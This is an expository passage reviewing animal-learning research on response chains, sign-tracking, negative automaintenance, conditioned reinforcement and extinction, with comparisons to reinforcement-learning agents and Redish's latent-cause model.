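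The amount of training matters too. In *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman*, by Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues, rats with moderate training made the first response in a chain less often after the second had stopped working, but rats with extended training did not. Long practice had the same effect on people who learned a single chain, but not on people who learned three. The overtrained rats resemble an agent that relies on stored values and must repeat the chain to correct them.

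Free food can also keep animals performing a chain of responses that no longer earns any. Bell, McDevitt and Goldenberg (2007), in *The Influence of Intertrial Interval Food on Extinction and Devaluation*, stopped rewarding a three-link chain but kept delivering food between trials. Responding declined but did not extinguish. In one condition, devaluing the last link reduced responding in the first link but not in the middle one. No rule that works backward one link at a time would predict this.

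### Acting on the cue at the cost of food

Pigeons peck at a signal for food even when pecking achieves nothing. In Brown and Jenkins's experiments, a key lit up and grain followed, whatever the bird did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key within 160 trials. Most started between trials 20 and 40.

In 1969, Williams and Williams gave pigeons grain after a key lit up, but a peck at the key turned off the light and cancelled the grain. A bird that never pecked would get all the food. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one pigeon in their first experiment collected more than 90% of it. The others kept pecking and missed many meals.

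In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave pigeons a red key on which pecking cancelled the food and a white key on which it made no difference. They matched how often food came on the two kinds of trial. The pigeons responded differently to the two keys, so they were sensitive to the rule, but they still pecked the red key even though doing so lost them food.

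One explanation is that the bird keeps relearning the association between the light and food. Whenever it doesn't peck, food follows the light and strengthens the association. The bird then pecks the light more, which cancels the food and weakens the association until the bird holds back again.

This resembles proxy-reward fixation but works differently. In the corridor, the learned signal reinforces staying because it is still present afterward. The pigeon's peck turns the signal off, so a rule that rewards actions for leading to valuable signals would discourage pecking. The light seems to draw the peck directly. The bird also still gets food on some trials, whereas a fixated agent gets none.

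A standard temporal-difference agent that learned the value of pecking and of not pecking would eventually stop pecking. To reproduce the pigeons' behaviour, *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* combines two learning systems. One learns where actions lead and plans accordingly. The other attaches value to individual objects, such as the key, and favours acting on a valued object regardless of the result. With one group of settings, simulated birds lost almost half of the 50 rewards available per session and did not improve. Different settings reproduced the behaviour of the one successful pigeon. The two systems can therefore account for the range of behaviour, but fitting that pigeon separately is a weaker test than predicting its behaviour in advance.

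Keller and Marian Breland, who had worked with Skinner and trained animals for commercial displays, described a similar problem in 1961. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" for food began, after weeks or months, to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Some took about ten minutes to move four coins two metres, and so earned too little food. A raccoon rubbed its coins together and dipped them into the container without letting go. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift" because the animals drifted towards the way their species handles food.

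Delay alone should have discouraged these habits, since a pig that tossed its coins had to wait longer to eat. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) explained such cases by distinguishing what generates behaviour from what selects it, as biologists distinguish variation from natural selection. A situation can generate behaviour before reinforcement selects it. On this view, a coin that reliably leads to food keeps prompting the pig to root, even though rooting earns nothing. The Brelands reported observations from their work rather than controlled experiments, so we can't tell from their account whether this explanation or another is right.

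Rats show the same tendency to different degrees. In the usual test, a lever enters the cage shortly before food arrives elsewhere, whatever the rat does. Rats called sign-trackers approach the lever, while goal-trackers go to where the food will appear. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* notes that both kinds learn equally well that the lever precedes food. In *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, 29 of the 47 rats were sign-trackers, seven were goal-trackers and 11 did some of each.

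The lever can also reinforce new behaviour. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, more than 1,500 rats could poke their noses into a port to bring the lever back briefly. The lever reinforced poking in all three groups, but most strongly in sign-trackers. A lever that predicts food equally well for two animals can therefore reinforce behaviour more strongly in one than in the other.

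Sign-tracking is also hard to extinguish. *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, a study of brain activity, cites earlier findings that sign-tracking persists more than goal-tracking both when food stops and when food loses its appeal. Ahrens and colleagues reported in 2016 that this resistance is specific to the cue, since sign-trackers gave up a response that had earned food about as readily as other rats did. In the usual test, a rat loses little by approaching the lever, because the food arrives anyway. The pigeons lost food because the experimenters withheld it whenever a bird approached the cue.

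### Do these stimuli reinforce behaviour or point to food?

Psychologists disagree about whether a food-paired stimulus strengthens the response before it. *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) reviews the evidence and suggests that such stimuli may instead work as signposts. On this account, an animal presses for a light because the light shows the way to food. Such an animal would resemble an agent that uses a learned value only to choose where to go, rather than to strengthen its actions as in conditioned reinforcement.

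Part of Shahan's case concerns resistance to change, or how well a behaviour persists when something disrupts it. If conditioned reinforcers strengthen behaviour, changing how they are arranged should alter this resistance, but in the studies he reviews it appears not to.

Even food can work as a signal. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes a pigeon experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which food in one place meant that the next food would be somewhere else. The birds moved to the other place, although simple strengthening predicts that they would return to where they had just eaten. But a learner that can remember where it last ate could also be reinforced for switching, so the result is evidence mainly against the simplest version of strengthening.

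Experiments on choice provide evidence for conditioned reinforcement. In *Devaluation of stimuli contingent on choice*, Dunn, Williams and Royalty (1987) let pigeons choose between two keys, each of which led to its own stimulus and then to a chance of food. They sometimes interrupted the choice with 15 seconds in which no food was available. When they showed one key's stimulus during these interruptions, the birds chose that key less. Dunn and colleagues took this as evidence for conditioned reinforcement, but a defender of signposts could reply that the stimulus had become a less reliable sign of food.

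Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, addressed another explanation, that animals respond only to how soon food will come. They used two three-link chains with the same time to food and the same overall probability of food. In some phases, the middle stimulus of one chain always led to food and the middle stimulus of the other never did. In these phases, the birds responded more in the first link, and three of the four responded faster there than in the last link, right before the food.

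This is a problem for the signpost account and for an agent that learns average values. If food is worth 1, two middle stimuli that each lead to food half the time are worth 0.5 each. Making one worth 1 and the other worth 0 leaves the average at 0.5, so the first link should be no more attractive than before. The birds behaved as if the good signal encouraged them more than the bad one discouraged them. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* raises the same difficulty for conditioned reinforcement, because if a signal for food becomes reinforcing, a signal for no food might be expected to work against it.

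Knowing that a stimulus leads to food may not be enough to make it reinforcing. In part of *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats learned that cue A came before cue B, and then that B came before food. The rats pressed a lever for B, but pressed no more for A than for a control cue. Cues like A do lead rats to expect food in other experiments, so if that expectation were enough, the rats should have pressed more for A too. A *Correction* (2014) to the sign-tracking study of 47 rats makes clear that rats worked harder for a lever than for a tone when both had signalled the same food at the same time. That difference is even harder to explain by what the cues predicted alone.

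Neither account explains all of these results. Animals seem able to use a stimulus as a guide, and some stimuli also come to attract them, to a degree that depends on the stimulus and the animal.

### Extinguished behaviour comes back

Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate to a metronome that came before meat powder, and stopped salivating when the powder no longer came. After a break of minutes or hours, the metronome made them salivate again. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) reviews this effect, called spontaneous recovery, along with other kinds of relapse. Recovery is greater after longer breaks and shrinks with repeated extinction, but some rats still showed it after more than a hundred rounds. Thrailkill and Bouton's rats also pulled more at the start of each extinction session than at the end of the previous one.

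A change of place can have the same effect. In renewal, an animal learns a response in one setting, loses it in a second and shows it again when it returns to the first. The response can also reappear in a setting the animal has never seen. Anselme and Güntürkün conclude that the original learning depends little on context, while the learning that food has stopped depends on it heavily. In reinstatement, a free reward or shock after extinction is enough to bring the response back.

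In a chain of responses, the previous response can serve as the context for the next. Trott, in *Renewal of an Extinguished Behavior in the Context of a Preceding Response*, summarises experiments in which a change of surroundings directly affected the first response, while the final response seemed to depend only on how much the animal had made the first. A rat may therefore stop pulling when it has not pressed first, and start again when pulling follows the usual press.

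Animals also tend to relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. This is weaker evidence that the old learning survived, because an algorithm that had unlearned most of it could also relearn faster. A value that has fallen to 0.1 has less far to rise than one starting at 0, and a neural network whose outputs have become random may keep useful connections in its hidden layer.

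Spontaneous recovery is harder to explain by simple decay. A network that Ward's rule has pushed back towards random outputs will produce random outputs the next day if its input is the same. To show spontaneous recovery, it would need some input that changes with time. Adding the room as an input could produce some renewal, because training in one room would then only partly change the outputs in another.

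Ward's rule does match one feature of early extinction, which is that animals try a wider variety of behaviour when a reliable response stops working. But they may also respond harder for a while, which psychologists call an extinction burst. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that all of this makes sense outside the laboratory, where food that has run out often returns. Bumblebees and hummingbirds, for example, leave an empty flower and come back once the nectar has had time to refill. An animal that forgot what it knew about the flower would have to discover it again.

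### Learning that the situation has changed

In 2007, David Redish and colleagues proposed a model that adds a second process to temporal-difference learning. The first process learns the value of each situation, and the second identifies which situation the agent is in from the cues around it. When an expected reward repeatedly fails to arrive, the second process becomes more likely to treat the cues as a new situation with its own value. Extinction then changes the new value but not the old one.

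Suppose pressing a bar in room A has a value of 1, and the food stops when the rat moves to room B. If both rooms share a single value and the learning rate is 0.1, 20 unrewarded presses would reduce that value to 0.12. If the rat instead recognises a new situation after three presses, the old value stops falling at 0.73. The rat soon gives up pressing in room B, but back in room A the cues match the old situation, so it starts pressing again at once. This can also explain spontaneous recovery if the passage of time counts as one of the cues. It also suggests why intermittent reward produces persistence, since missing rewards are then a normal part of the old situation.

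Redish and colleagues also used the model to explain some problem gambling. If a gambler who has won treats later losses as belonging to a different situation, the losses never lower the value of the situation in which betting paid. The gambler may then keep returning because of that old value, however often they lose.

The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because a modeller with enough freedom to decide when the agent splits one situation into two can fit many results after the fact. A better test is whether the model predicts something new. For example, if an abrupt change makes an animal infer a new situation, a gradual one might not, and the animal would then have to revise what it originally learned.

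In 2013, Samuel Gershman and colleagues studied extinction in rats that had learned to fear a tone followed by a shock. One group then heard the tone without any shocks. Another received occasional shocks that became rarer until they stopped, and a third received shocks that became more frequent. Fear returned least in the rats whose shocks had gradually stopped, although they had received more shocks during extinction than the first group. If the tone's learned value simply decayed when shocks were missing, it should have stayed higher in those rats. The experiment used fear instead of food, so it does not directly test how long an animal will work for a signal after the food has stopped.
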